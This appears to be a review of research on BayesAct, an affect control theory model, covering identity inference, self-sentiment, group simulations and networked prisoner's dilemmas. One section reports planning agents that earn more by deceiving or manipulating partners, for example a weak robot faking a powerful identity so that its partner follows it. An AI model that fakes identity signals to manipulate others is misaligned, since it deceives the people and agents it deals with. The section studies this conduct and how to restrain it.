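Hoey and colleagues conclude that about 50 guesses are enough for noise of up to 2.0, which can turn "apprehend" into "confide in". That conclusion is generous, because an error of 2.4 is a distance of about 1.5 points, at which the agent could easily mistake a professor for a student, though it would still distinguish either from a robber. At a noise of 5.0, which is enough to confuse "collaborate with" and "kill", a tutor with 200 guesses failed to identify a student at all.

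With 50 guesses, raising the noise from 0 to 2.0 increased the error about elevenfold, but an agent's average deflection rose only from 3.7 to 4.6. Hoey and colleagues explain that the agents knew how noisy the channel was and averaged the errors out. Low deflection is poor evidence that an agent has understood someone, because the agent calculates it from its own beliefs and can get a low value even when it is wrong about the other party.

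It is harder for an agent to identify a partner whose identity changes. In one example, a partner moved back and forth between two identities about 4.2 points apart, at 0.25 points per step, and stayed at each for 40 steps. The agent's estimate lagged about 30 steps behind, so it would reach each identity only about ten steps before the partner began to move away again.

Large errors were less frequent when the partner's identity changed more slowly. With 100 guesses and a noise of 0.5, the error exceeded 1.0 in about 13 of 200 steps when the identity moved at 0.1 points per step, and in 54 when it moved at 0.5. One passage of the paper says that agents cope with speeds up to 0.5, but the tabulated results support a limit nearer 0.1. The agents lagged partly because they were set to assume that identities hardly ever change. Agents that expected change would follow a partner faster, but would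 also read more into a single odd remark.

All of these partners were simulated with the same theory that the agent uses. Interact generated the actions of both the robber and the student in the recorded examples, and the partners in the other simulations were BayesAct agents with the same dictionary and equations as the agent that had to identify them. The assumed level of noise was also right, or nearly so. The results therefore show that the particle filter can recover an identity from the actions the theory predicts for it. A real customer may have different feelings about salesmen, be distracted or in a hurry, or fake an identity, and the simulations don't show how many turns an agent would need with such a person.

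### Identities that people negotiate

The same model can also serve as a theory about people. Schröder, Hoey and Rogers make this case to sociologists in *Modeling Dynamic Identities and Uncertainty in Social Interactions*, published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2016. They start from the paradox that people in a culture largely agree on what a mother or an executive is like, yet in any particular encounter they have to work out who has which identity, and the answer can shift.

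In BayesAct, each person acts on an uncertain belief about both people's identities, and each act gives the other person evidence. According to Kroska and colleagues, stable patterns of interaction can emerge from initially uncertain perceptions. In an example from a poster by the same three researchers, a "winner" and a "foe" had each identified the other by step 21.

People can also learn about themselves in this way. In some of the Waterloo simulations, an agent that began with almost no idea of its own identity settled on one because of how a partner with a firm identity treated it. Schröder and colleagues suggest that a child, or a newcomer to a group, may be socialised similarly. This gives Cooley's looking-glass self a mechanism, in which people use how others treat them as evidence of who they are.

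The evidence for this model comes from simulations. Schröder and colleagues take their human data from experiments with the original theory, such as the study of leaders in a business game, and argue that these also support the new model. As with the first BayesAct agents, this evidence doesn't cover how quickly people change their minds about someone. A simulation in which a newcomer finds a role shows that the process is possible, but a different account of learning might produce the same outcome.

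Hoey and Schröder later applied the approach to conflicts over social change by simulating a coal miner and an environmentalist, but they were still proposing an agenda for empirical tests.

### A self with several identities

Neither version of the theory described so far explains why someone takes on one identity and not another. MacKinnon and Heise addressed this in 2010 with an affect control theory of self, in which each person has a fundamental self-sentiment, an EPA profile for "myself as I really am". People prefer identities that match this profile and feel inauthentic when they have to act in identities that don't. According to Kroska and colleagues, a job or a dominant person can force an unsuitable identity on someone, who later makes up for it with an identity that differs from the self in the opposite direction.

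This compensation works because the theory adds identities up. If f is the profile of the identity enacted at each time t, the recent feeling about oneself at time T is

s = Σ η^(T−t) f(t)

where η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast earlier identities fade. Hoey and Schröder (2015), in *Bayesian Affect Control Theory of Self*, point out an odd consequence. Someone who acts as a saint (evaluation 2.81) and then as a sinner (−1.68) ends up, with η = 0.6, at 0.6 × 2.81 − 1.68, or almost exactly zero. The two roles cancel, and the person feels neutral.

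Their alternative, BayesAct-S, makes the self a probability distribution that can have several peaks. Each new identity joins a mixture:

Pr(new self-feeling) = η Pr(old self-feeling) + (1 − η) Pr(identity just enacted)

This is easy to compute with samples. If η is 0.95, the program keeps 95 per cent of the old samples and takes the other 5 per cent from the latest identity.

Hoey and Schröder illustrate the difference with Sara Sim, a fictional chief executive. Her female identity is [1.60, 0.22, 0.42] and her executive identity is [1.26, 1.93, 1.44]. Their average over a day is close to "businesswoman". They think Sara more likely wants to be an executive at work and a woman with her partner, and would find the average identity unsatisfying in both places. If averaging were right, she could be a businesswoman both at work and on a date and feel entirely authentic.

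The two versions imply different behaviour for someone with a neutral sense of self who has had to spend the day as a saint. Under averaging, an evening as a sinner would restore the balance. The mixture version implies that the person should look for a neutral role instead, because acting as a sinner would add a second identity that does not fit their sense of self. Hoey and Schröder report that sociologists favoured the mixture in personal communication, but acknowledge that an experiment is needed to decide between the two versions.

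To measure inauthenticity, BayesAct-S uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

inauthenticity = ∫ Pr(recent self) ln [Pr(recent self) / Pr(fundamental self)] ds

The agent then seeks out whichever partner should make this number smallest. Hoey and Schröder simulated a woman who is in equal parts a daughter and an employer. She spent 20 steps with her mother, an employee or a stranger, and the program then predicted her inauthenticity after a further encounter with each:

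| First partner | Next: mother | Next: employee | Next: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 2.80 | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| Employee | 2.17 | 3.09 | 2.46 |
| Stranger | 2.27 | 2.37 | 2.96 |

After time with the employee, she does best to see her mother next, and after time with her mother, the employee. Repeating the same encounter is the worst choice in every row. This is largely because the program makes its prediction by mixing the self-feelings left by the two encounters. One encounter brings out the daughter and the other the employer, so together they come closest to a self that is half of each. The example illustrates how the model represents making up for a neglected identity, but it is not evidence that people choose their company this way.

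Parts of a self can also fade at different speeds. In another of Hoey and Schröder's examples, a daughter leaves home and soon feels less like a daughter, while her father feels as much a father as before. He contacts her more often to support that identity, and the contact leaves both of them feeling inauthentic.

A program for dementia caregivers has since used the idea that a person can hold several identities at once. *Preserving the self with artificial intelligence using VIPCare* describes how its developers entered each care-home resident's identities as probabilistic sentiment profiles, so that the program could suggest how staff should approach that resident. The developers found it harder to specify how the resident saw the caregiver. They first considered making every caregiver a "nurse", which makes sense for a resident who feels like a mother or a teacher, but does not suit every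 identity a resident may have.

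## When does planning lead an agent to deceive or manipulate?

An agent can learn who someone is from their behaviour only if the behaviour reflects their identity. In the simulations described so far, every partner acted in keeping with its identity. In *Monte-Carlo Planning for Socially Aligned Agents using Bayesian Affect Control Theory*, Asghar and Hoey (2015) let BayesAct agents plan many steps ahead, and some earned more by acting out of character.

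Two sets of shared expectations make this possible. One is the distribution over normative actions:

π†(f′_b) = ∫∫ Pr(f′ | f, τ, x) b(s)

This formula averages BayesAct's prediction over every state the agent considers possible and over both identities, which leaves a distribution over the act alone. Since everyone uses the same equations, an agent that picks the most likely act lets others infer its identity. The other set is the "social coordination bias", Pr(x′|f′, τ′, x, a), which links identities to what people will do in the task, such as followers going where leaders go. An agent can therefore change what its partner does by sending a false signal about its identity.

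In *Intelligent Affect*, Asghar and Hoey define *deception* as faking an identity by sending incorrect information through the way one acts. It becomes *manipulation* if the other party keeps its own identity and responds correctly to the fake one. In *altercasting*, the other party takes on an identity that complements the fake one. Suppose a first-year student speaks with a professor's authority. This is manipulation if a fellow student defers, as students do to professors, and altercasting if a real professor starts to feel and act like a student.

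Departing from the norm can also benefit the other party. In Asghar and Hoey's example, a teacher acts powerful and ruthless at the start of a course so that the students will work harder later, even though this feels slightly awkward.

### How the planner searches

The planner, POMCP-C, extends a method for POMDPs that David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010. The original method tries every possible action at every step, so it needs a short list of actions. Even with only five values for each of four action dimensions, an agent would have 5⁴ = 625 actions to try each time, which Asghar and Hoey found infeasible. POMCP-C samples actions instead and builds a tree of imagined futures:

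1. It draws one guess about the current state from the agent's belief.
2. At each point in the imagined future, it samples an action from the normative distribution. If this action is further than a set distance from those already in the tree at that point, it becomes a new branch.
3. The planner scores a new branch roughly, by playing out the rest of the future with quickly chosen actions.
4. If there is no new branch, it follows the existing branch with the highest value of V + c√(log N / n). V is the branch's average reward so far, N counts visits to this point and n counts visits to the branch. The second term favours branches that it has rarely tried.
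5. It simulates the partner's response and groups it with similar earlier responses. Without this grouping, no two imagined futures would ever pass through the same point.
6. It repeats these steps until time runs out, then takes the action with the highest average reward.

An agent with little time to plan examines a few actions, mostly close to the norm. With more time, it also examines actions further from the norm and predicts their consequences further ahead. In both of the games below, the reward counts only money or points, with no penalty for deflection, so sentiments affect the agent's choice only through the actions it samples and its predictions about its partner.

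### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each game, each player chooses between taking $1 from a common pile and giving the other player $10 from it. If both give, each earns $10, and if both take, each earns $1. A player who takes while the other gives earns $11 and leaves the other with nothing. Taking earns a player $1 more than giving, whatever the other player does.

Each agent starts out 80 per cent inclined to see both players as friends and 20 per cent as scrooges. It associates giving with "collaborate with", at [1.44, 1.11, 0.61], and taking with "abandon", at [−2.28, −0.48, −0.84]. Without planning, it tends to choose whichever is closer to the act with the lowest deflection:

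| Actor and partner | Words near the ideal act | Squared distance from "collaborate with" | Squared distance from "abandon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| friend and friend | treat, toast | 0.4 | 23.9 |
| friend and scrooge | reform, lend money to | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| scrooge and friend | curry favor, look away | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| scrooge and scrooge | borrow money, chastise | 9.6 | 2.7 |

A friend therefore gives even to a scrooge, and a scrooge takes from everyone. But the norm only weakly discourages taking. A friend facing a scrooge would switch to taking at about "glare at", which has a deflection of 6.0, compared with 4.6 for "reform". By the earlier formula with default settings, glaring is still about a quarter as likely as reforming, so a planner that samples many actions will soon come across it.

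Asghar and Hoey tested agents against eight kinds of opponent, in ten trials of 20 games each. Two were BayesAct agents, one with the same planning time as the tested agent and one with only one second. The other six followed fixed rules. "Two-out" gives twice and then always takes, while "tit-for-tat" starts by giving and then copies the agent's last move. The next table shows the agent's average earnings per game and the share of games in which it gave, calculated from both players' earnings. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

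| Opponent | 1 second | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always gives | $10.29 (71%) | $10.44 (57%) | $10.72 (28%) | $10.96 (5%) |
| always takes | $0.67 (34%) | $0.89 (11%) | $0.93 (7%) | $0.93 (8%) |
| two-out | $1.50 (50%) | $1.83 (17%) | $1.92 (8%) | $1.88 (13%) |
| tit-for-tat | $7.86 (75%) | $3.57 (23%) | $2.27 (9%) | $1.64 (2%) |

When the agent planned for two minutes instead of one second, it earned $0.67 more per game against a partner who always gave, and the partner earned $6.65 less. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the agent earned over $6 less per game with the extra planning.

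Asghar and Hoey attribute the agents' taking to short-term thinking caused by the discount factor, but that can only be part of the reason. In their set-up, each game takes two steps, so giving forever to a tit-for-tat player is worth 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 53, while taking forever is worth about 15. An agent that knew its opponent's rule would therefore give. But these agents predict a partner's moves from its identity, which changes slowly in the model, so they probably expected a friendly partner to forgive them for longer than a tit-for-tat player does.

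With a discount factor of 0.99, agents that planned for two minutes averaged $7.33 against tit-for-tat. They earned about as much against a player who takes only after two defections in a row ($7.28, compared with $3.98 with a discount factor of 0.9) and one who gives only after two gifts in a row ($7.63, compared with $1.72 with 0.9).

When two BayesAct agents had equal planning time and a discount factor of 0.9, they cooperated if they planned for less than ten seconds. With more time, one of them would try taking, and both ended up taking. At a discount factor of 0.99, *Intelligent Affect* reports constant cooperation, while the technical report mentions occasional defections with 60 seconds or more of planning. Ten trials are too few to settle such details, and Asghar and Hoey draw cautious conclusions.

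An agent with more planning time than its partner seldom gained from it. In one run, an agent with 120 seconds to plan chose "take" in the first game and "give" in the next nine. Its partner, which had one second, accepted part of the blame for the first game and lowered its opinion of itself. It then sent colder signals, which lowered the agent's opinion of itself too. By game 10 both felt bad and powerless, though they still chose "give". From game 11 on, the agent always chose "take".

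These agents were selfish, but their selfishness was plain from the money they took. Asghar and Hoey also found that adding noise to players' manner rarely made much difference, because their moves were stronger evidence of identity. Faking a friendly manner should therefore work best when the partner has little other evidence to judge by.

### Faking power to choose the destination

The second game is based on the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Two robots move along a line with a goal at each end. Each robot can earn up to 100 points per step for its preferred goal and up to 30 for the other, but only if its partner is close by. Each robot knows only its own preference. The evaluation in a robot's identity indicates which end it prefers. By a shared rule, the weaker and quieter robot follows the stronger and livelier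 one.

The robots learn each other's identities from messages, which are EPA profiles. In the simple version of the game, the normative message is the average of the two identities. On a poster about this work, Asghar and Hoey show how a weak robot can exploit this. Its true identity is [2, −1, −1] and its partner's is [−2, 1, 1]:

| | Honest message | Faked message |
|---|---|---|
| Identity the weak robot uses | [2, −1, −1] | [2, 2, 2] |
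| Message (average with [−2, 1, 1]) | [0, 0, 0] | [0, 1.5, 1.5] |
| What the partner infers (2 × message − [−2, 1, 1]) | [2, −1, −1] | [2, 2, 2] |
| Who leads | the partner | the weak robot |

The partner's arithmetic is correct in both columns. The partner still has the correct identity for itself and follows the shared rule, so this is manipulation rather than altercasting. The experiments did not measure altercasting.

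The planner is more likely to find this trick if it samples more widely. The faked message is about 90 times less likely to be sampled than the honest one when the variance around the norm is 0.5, but only three times less likely when the variance is 2.

Asghar and Hoey counted a game as manipulated if the weak robot convinced its partner that the weak robot was the stronger or livelier of the two, and so brought the partner to the weak robot's preferred goal. When both robots planned for two seconds with narrow sampling, this happened in 80 of 1,000 games. A better initial estimate of the partner's identity raised the number to 150. They then also gave the weak robot more time and wider sampling, with up to six branches at each point instead of three, while its partner still had two seconds. In the full BayesAct version, the normative message is the one with the lowest deflection.

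| Weak robot's planning time | Manipulations per 100 games, simple version | Points per game | Manipulations per 100 games, full BayesAct | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 7 | 425 | 9 | 416 |
| 30 seconds | 32 | 1,002 | 26 | 765 |
| 60 seconds | 37 | 1,076 | 32 | 872 |
| 120 seconds | 39 | 1,149 | 35 | 934 |
| 360 seconds | 45 | 1,192 | 38 | 967 |
| 600 seconds | 48 | 1,222 | 41 | 1,014 |

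The robots spent about half of each 40-step game settling who would lead, so perfect manipulation would earn about 2,000 points and following the partner about 600. With wider sampling but only two seconds to plan, the weak robot earned less than a follower would have, and it manipulated less often than with narrow sampling. The wider choice of messages helped only when the robot had time to evaluate them.

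Manipulation was slightly rarer in the full version. Asghar and Hoey attribute this to harder planning, with 18 sentiments to track instead of nine, and not to restraint from the norm. A modest penalty for deflection would probably not have stopped the weak robot either, because successful manipulation gains it up to 70 points per step, while everyday events in the theory typically cause deflections below 10.

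### Feeling as the default

In the two-level version of BayesAct, whether an agent follows the norm depends on how sure it is of the facts. *Denotative and connotative management of uncertainty* (Hoey, MacKinnon and Schröder, 2021) presents this version as a dual-process model of human decisions in which feeling is the quick default.

The *somatic transform* links the two levels. If x is a factual label, y a sentiment and M(x) the average rating of that label, *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* makes a pair more likely the closer y is to M(x):

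G(x, y) ∝ exp[−(y − M(x))²/λ²]

A small λ (the paper's γ) ties labels and sentiments tightly together. Each level then updates the other:

P′(x) ∝ P(x) ∫ P(y) G(x, y) dy

P′(y) ∝ P(y) Σₓ P(x) G(x, y)

In the paper's example, someone sees a woman in a white coat who might be a nurse, with a potency of 1.9, or a doctor, with 2.95. She then gives an order, which suggests a powerful person. Suppose this impression has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 0.2. The integral is then about three times as large for "doctor" as for "nurse", so the feeling of power triples the odds that she is a doctor. How much that matters depends on how sure the observer was beforehand:

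| Probability of "nurse" before | Probability of "nurse" after |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 99% | 97% |

The feeling has the same strength in every row, but it can reverse an uncertain judgement and barely affects a confident one.

*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* uses the model to explain three well-known psychological findings. One comes from an experiment by the psychologist Kees van den Bos, in which people felt better when they could voice an opinion about how to share out payoffs, especially if the experimenter had reminded them of times when they felt uncertain. The paper represents the uncertain participants as "anxious students" and voicing an opinion as "compromising with" someone. The predicted pleasantness of their emotion rises from −0.84 to 2.31 when they have a voice, while for ordinary students it rises only from 1.5 to 1.94. These predictions match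 the pattern in the experiment, but they come from the original theory's equations, and the researchers chose the labels knowing the result.

The second finding is that people like a prize more once it is theirs. In the simulation, a participant who is at first 80 per cent sure that their prize is bad becomes only 34 per cent sure, because they believe they are good and expect good people to have good things. The effect is stronger when the participant is more certain of being good.

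For the third, they simulate Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people give an obviously wrong answer because everyone else in the group has done so. The simulated participant starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the correct answer is wrong, which rises to 67 per cent after five people have contradicted that answer. The paper explains this as people falling back on feeling. However, each contradiction also counts as evidence, since the model assumes that others are right 85 per cent of the time. If that holds whichever answer is correct, the evidence alone would raise the suspicion to more than 99 per cent after five people, so sentiment slows conformity in this simulation.

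### What could restrain a manipulator

*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* acknowledges that a purely rational agent could use fake emotional signals to exploit BayesAct agents. It argues that emotions are very hard to fake, and that other people would notice small inconsistencies across situations, feel some deflection and stop dealing with the offender. The paper adds that some deviants persuade enough people to adopt their ways, which then become the norm.

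This argument is more convincing for people than for machines. A person's face and voice may reveal a deception unless the person controls them, whereas an artificial agent only picks three numbers. In the robot game, a false message carried no greater penalty than a true one. Shunning an offender also requires other partners, which a two-player game does not have.

The dual-process account does more to describe when an agent will manipulate than to prevent manipulation. Because an agent that predicts its partner well is least restrained by sentiments, the agent best able to exploit its partner is also the least restrained. The robot results are consistent with this, since a better estimate of the partner's identity nearly doubled the number of manipulations before the weak robot had any extra planning time.

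A designer could instead limit how far from the norm an agent may search, or penalise it for signalling an identity that it does not believe it has. Asghar and Hoey did not test such a penalty. With two seconds of planning, narrow sampling kept manipulation to 15 per cent of games or fewer. All the longer runs used wide sampling, so they do not show whether narrow sampling would still limit manipulation if the agent planned for ten minutes.

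## What happens in groups of more than two?

The robots that manipulated their partners did so in two-player games, where there were no witnesses or alternative partners. A group adds both, but it also goes beyond affect control theory's equations, which cover one actor, one behaviour and one object. Three people can form six pairs of actor and object, and eight people can form 56. The theory predicts what a given actor will do to a given object, but not which pair will interact next.

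*Analyzing Small Groups*, the manual for a simulation program by Heise, illustrates the problem with a son who insults his father while his mother is in the room. The insult causes a deflection of 17.6, of which 8.7 concerns the son's identity and 8.2 the father's. For each possible next pair, the manual calculates the best act and the deflection that would remain after it:

| Actor | Object | Remaining deflection | Ideal act |
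|---|---|---|---|
| father | mother | 3.9 | [3.6, 3.3, 1.2] |
| son | mother | 6.2 | [3.8, 0.5, 1.2] |
| mother | father | 9.5 | [4.3, 1.7, 1.0] |
| mother | son | 11.3 | [2.2, 2.1, 0.9] |
| son | father | 14.0 | [4.0, −0.4, 0.6] |
| father | son | 15.9 | [2.0, 3.2, 0.6] |

Even an extremely kind and slightly submissive act by the son would leave a deflection of 14.0 between him and his father, because the insult has damaged both men's standing. Either man can reach a lower deflection by interacting with the mother, whose standing is intact.

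The mother has a deflection of zero, and the program lists her emotion as "satisfied". The theory can predict how she now sees her husband and son, but it has no equation for how watching the scene affects her. Morgan, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in *Modeling the Culture of Online Collaborative Groups with Affect Control Theory* (2019). Because of it, the theory cannot fully describe the state of a group.

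### Heise's small-group model

Heise's program, GroupSimulator, adds rules for taking turns. He published the model in 2013, and it handles groups of three to 25 members. Each member gets an identity profile, drawn at random around an average that the user sets. A turn then has these steps:

1. **Reply.** With a probability set by the user, the last actor and object simply swap places, as in a question and answer.
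2. **Choose the actor.** Otherwise, the member with the greatest personal deflection acts next. The idea is that acting relieves tension, so the others give way to whoever needs it most.
3. **Choose the object.** The actor picks the member with whom the best possible act would leave the least deflection. The object can also be the whole group, whose profile is the average of its members' profiles.
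4. **Act.** The program calculates the best act with the usual formula and updates the impressions of the actor and the object. If the act addresses the whole group, the program can apply it to every other member too.
5. **Feel.** It calculates everyone's emotions from their new impressions, and the next turn begins.

In the family example, the son has slightly more deflection than his father, so he acts next unless the program forces a reply. He turns to his mother, which leaves each of them with at most 6.2 points of deflection. His father still has 8.2, so he acts after that. The son's action has not reduced his father's deflection, and no one has answered the insult.

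A different rule in the second step would change who acts next. Users can also give the turn to the calmest member, here the mother, or to whoever can produce the least jarring event, here the father. According to the manual, it offers several rules because researchers poorly understand how people allocate turns outside routines such as questions and answers.

Heise compared the model with recordings of mock juries from the 1950s. Hoey, Schröder and colleagues recount in *Better Hooks to Catch Better Fish* that the jurors listened to a recorded trial and deliberated in a judicial complex, supervised by a court bailiff. Researchers then sorted each act into one of the 12 categories of Interaction Process Analysis, a scheme by the social psychologist Robert Bales that covers positive reactions, answers, questions and negative reactions. Heise had placed these categories in EPA space, so he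 could translate the program's profiles into them.

The jurors mostly gave information and opinions, and next most often agreed with one another. These three of the twelve categories made up 95 per cent of their acts. GroupSimulator reproduced this distribution, which shows that the theory can generate the general tone of a working group. But a distribution this concentrated has little detail to match, and it does not show who spoke to whom or in what order.

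Hoey and colleagues also warn of overfitting, because many of the turn-taking settings come from outside the theory. The program has other limits that matter for a jury. Its members cannot change identities during a discussion or disagree about what is happening, so no juror can come to see another as a bully. Their only goal is to keep deflection low, whereas a real jury has to reach a verdict.

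### Simulated software teams

Sorting one hour of group discussion by hand takes a person between 8 and 50 hours. Hoey and colleagues therefore tried to automate the sorting of comments on GitHub, where programmers propose and discuss changes to one another's software. Four people labelled 3,000 comments with Bales's categories and ten emotions, and a label counted if three of the four agreed. A program then learned to predict the labels from statistical patterns in each comment's words.

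The classifier did badly on fine distinctions. On the F1 scale, where 100 means a classifier finds every case without false alarms, it scored 64 for agreement, 13 for antagonism and 0 for anger. One comment that human labellers marked as antagonistic was "Kill this method with an axe and then burn its body". The classifier did much better on broader distinctions, scoring 93 for telling questions from answers and 98.5 for telling positive from negative emotions.

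These labels are not EPA profiles. A positive or negative label corresponds roughly to evaluation, but says little about how powerful or lively a comment is. For the profiles in their simulations, Hoey and colleagues instead surveyed 503 GitHub users, who rated 587 identities, behaviours and other concepts. They used the results to compare a team of equals with a leader and two newcomers in GroupSimulator:

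| Member | Average profile | Mean deflection |
|---|---|---|
| each of three developers | [1.61, 1.91, 1.76] | 7.41 |
| leader | [2.67, 2.37, 2.27] | 6.39 |
| each of two newcomers | [1.78, 0.77, 0.62] | 5.5 |

Joking was the most common behaviour in both teams. The leader gave more information than the newcomers and was never hostile. The newcomers asked more questions, and the developers showed more antagonism.

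This happens because, in the equations, being acted on makes a person seem less powerful, which disturbs a powerful identity most. A developer who has lost power this way tries to regain it by acting on a colleague, who then loses power too. Newcomers have less power to lose, so they can put up with the leader's jokes and instructions.

*Affective Dynamics and Control in Group Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and colleagues, 2018) reports the same simulations but describes a different rule for choosing the next actor, in which the turn goes to the member whose act would reduce deflection most. The family example shows that such details can determine who acts.

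Morgan and colleagues expected groups of equals to have more deflection than groups with a boss, because equals must keep renegotiating who leads. They tested this in GroupSimulator by giving every member an evaluation and activity of 1 and varying only potency. Three equals each had a potency of 1.5, while a boss had 2.5 and two clients had 0.5 each. The group with a boss had less deflection under most conditions. Its deflection fell as members replied to one another more often, but the equals had the least deflection when they returned 70 to 80 per cent of acts. Above that rate, two members could get stuck in an exchange that disconfirmed both their identities, and the third had no chance to interrupt.

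Part of the apparent benefit of having a boss may come from the potency values chosen. Average potency was 1.5 in the group of equals but only about 1.2 in the group with a boss, and less powerful people lose less when others act on them. The earlier comparison has the same problem, with averages of 1.9 and 1.3. A boss at 2.5 with two clients at 1.0 would have kept the average at 1.5 and isolated the effect of rank.

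Lower deflection did not mean a happier group. Morgan and colleagues found more negative behaviour in the groups with a boss, partly because clients ignored or evaded a boss who seemed aggressive. In preliminary simulations, members of these groups also often felt worse. This fits the theory, which treats deflection and emotion as separate. Neither set of simulations was compared with the behaviour of real software teams, so the predictions about rank remain untested.

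### A prisoner's dilemma with 169 players

GroupSimulator's members act only to maintain identities. In *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, Joshua Jung and Jesse Hoey studied groups whose members also act to earn points. They placed 169 BayesAct agents on a network, where each agent played 60 rounds with its neighbours. In each round, an agent either cooperated with all its neighbours or defected against all of them.

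The simulations covered three payoff tables on a square grid and on two random networks averaging about five and eight neighbours. In one table, defecting against a cooperator earned 3 points instead of 2, and in another it earned 11 instead of 10, which made the temptation to defect much weaker relative to the rewards. Each combination ran 20 times.

Jung and Hoey wanted agents that play like people, whether or not this earns the most. They took five properties of human play from a review of earlier experiments:

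- The structure of the network makes little difference once players have more than two neighbours.
- Cooperation starts at 55 to 70 per cent, falls for about 20 rounds and then settles at a lower level, but not at zero.
- Players who cooperate more earn less.
- Most players are "moody conditional cooperators", who are more likely to cooperate if their neighbours have just done so and if they have just done so themselves.
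- The other players fall into smaller groups who mostly or always cooperate, or mostly or always defect.

One version of the agents used BayesAct's default sentiments, giving cooperation the sentiment for "flatter" and defection the sentiment for "abandon". The other used ratings from people who had played the game. They rated cooperation [1.4, 0.1, 0.2] and defection [−0.7, 0.9, 0.7], so defecting seemed only mildly bad and rather powerful. For comparison, a third group of agents copied a neighbour, either one chosen at random or the one who had scored best.

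Each percentage below is the share of tested settings in which agents showed a property, except in the first row, where it is the share of rounds with no significant difference between networks.

| Property | BayesAct, default sentiments | BayesAct, players' ratings | Imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network makes little difference | 96% | 91% | 6% |
| Cooperation falls, then settles | not in general | not in general | no |
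| Cooperators earn less | 100% | 74% | 30% |
| More cooperation after cooperating | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| More cooperation near cooperators | 22% | 44% | 100% |
| Human-like mix of player types | 100% without planning time | 0% | 3% |

Jung and Hoey conclude that BayesAct reproduced four of the five properties, counting moody conditional cooperation as a partial success. The imitators reproduced only moody conditional cooperation, which their designers had built in. BayesAct agents look more human than the imitators, whose cooperation usually collapsed to zero or climbed above its starting level. But the total of four combines results from different versions of the agent. The version that used real players' ratings matched human play less well than the default, although one would expect better data to help.

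Some of the matches also have simpler explanations. BayesAct can track only one partner, so Jung and Hoey averaged each agent's neighbours into a single opponent. If half the neighbours "flatter" and half "abandon", the agent perceives one act at [−0.1, 0.5, 0.0], which none of them performed. An agent that sees only this average has little reason to behave differently on another network. Averaging also makes it harder for agents to respond to particular neighbours, and their response to what neighbours did was tiny even where it was statistically significant. In one setting, default agents without planning time cooperated 50.5 per cent of the time when most neighbours had cooperated and 49.1 per cent when most had defected.

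The same agents cooperated 69 per cent of the time after cooperating and 31 per cent after defecting. A mood that persists could explain this, but so could a mix of steady cooperators and steady defectors, because the figures pool agents whose initial identities ranged from good to bad. Checking whether each agent's choices depend on its own previous choice would separate the two explanations.

More planning time reduced cooperation, as it had between two players. In one setting, cooperation fell from 50 per cent without planning to 39 per cent with ten seconds of it. Within a game, however, cooperation usually changed by less than five percentage points, so the agents did not reproduce the decline seen in people. Jung and Hoey suggest, but do not test, letting agents revise their view of others faster and keep a separate model of each neighbour. Both changes would make retaliation easier.

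### How a partner's identity alters cooperation

Khan and Hoey (2017), in *How Different Identities Affect Cooperation*, asked people directly whom they would cooperate with. They chose 27 identities spread across EPA space and wrote a one-off prisoner's dilemma about each. About 1,000 people answered each question. The share who would cooperate ranged from 83 per cent with a father to 20 per cent with a scoundrel. It was 75 per cent with a neighbour and 23 per cent with a bully.

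The partner's goodness was by far the strongest predictor. Leaving out the smaller terms, the fitted equation is:

share cooperating ≈ 0.55 + 0.14 × evaluation

Each extra point of evaluation adds about 14 percentage points. The full equation, which includes power, activity and their products, accounts for 80 per cent of the variation between identities. Canadian students had rated these identities about 15 years earlier, so the result also suggests that such sentiments are fairly stable.

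Some identities do not fit the pattern. The short equation predicts 41 per cent cooperation with auditors, who have an evaluation of −0.97, but 65 per cent of people would cooperate with one. These people may have been thinking about what auditors do, and EPA profiles omit that kind of knowledge.

In BayesAct's model of the game, a friend cooperates even with a scrooge, in the hope of reforming him, but only 29 per cent of the respondents would do so. Khan and Hoey did not ask respondents how they saw themselves, so the respondents may not have felt like friends. If they did, the model overestimates how willing friends are to cooperate with scrooges.

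Khan and Hoey also found that payoffs had little influence, but they mainly varied whether outcomes appeared as gains or losses and kept the ratios between payoffs roughly constant. The study therefore does not show that people ignore a larger temptation to defect. The respondents were 95 per cent male and made hypothetical choices, with no further rounds in which a partner could retaliate.

### Shared roles as a way to handle uncertainty

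Hoey and MacKinnon suggest that groups might need shared sentiments because no agent can work through every combination of states of mind the others could be in. An agent among other intelligent agents has to predict what they will do while they try to predict what it will do. If each of eight people could be in any of ten states of mind, there would be 10⁸, or 100 million, combinations to consider.

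According to *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, an agent that reaches this limit has two poor options. It can trust its predictions and ignore the evidence, which makes it slow to adapt, or it can follow the latest evidence and lose the ability to anticipate change. Statisticians call these errors underfitting and overfitting, and the paper's title attributes underfitting to liberals and overfitting to conservatives.

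Members of a group have less to plan for when they share a simplified picture of social life. If everyone expects good people to do good things, nobody has to consider what to do about a good person behaving badly until it happens, and only then does anyone need to think more carefully. The expectations must be shared because an agent that simplifies the world in its own way cannot predict what others will do.

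On this view, groups use roles and norms to keep their members predictable. A 2020 paper by Hoey, listed by the University of Waterloo, states this claim in its title, *Structure is Management of Uncertainty in Groups*, and a 2021 article in *Entropy* extends the idea to freedom and equality. The simulations of bosses and clients fit the argument, since clear ranks made events less jarring. But they used a model that already assumes shared sentiments, so they cannot show that groups develop roles for this reason. An experiment could test this by making a group's task more or less predictable and measuring whether members rely more on their roles when the task is less predictable.

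By this argument, an artificial agent would have to share a group's expectations to be a predictable member of it. Hoey and colleagues propose adding bots to online teams as a "social lubricant", or having software suggest how members should talk to one another. But every member was artificial in the group simulations described here. Jung and Hoey cite evidence that people play differently when they know their partner is a machine, so even an agent that plays the way people play with each other may change how a human group behaves.

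## What happened when people used these agents?

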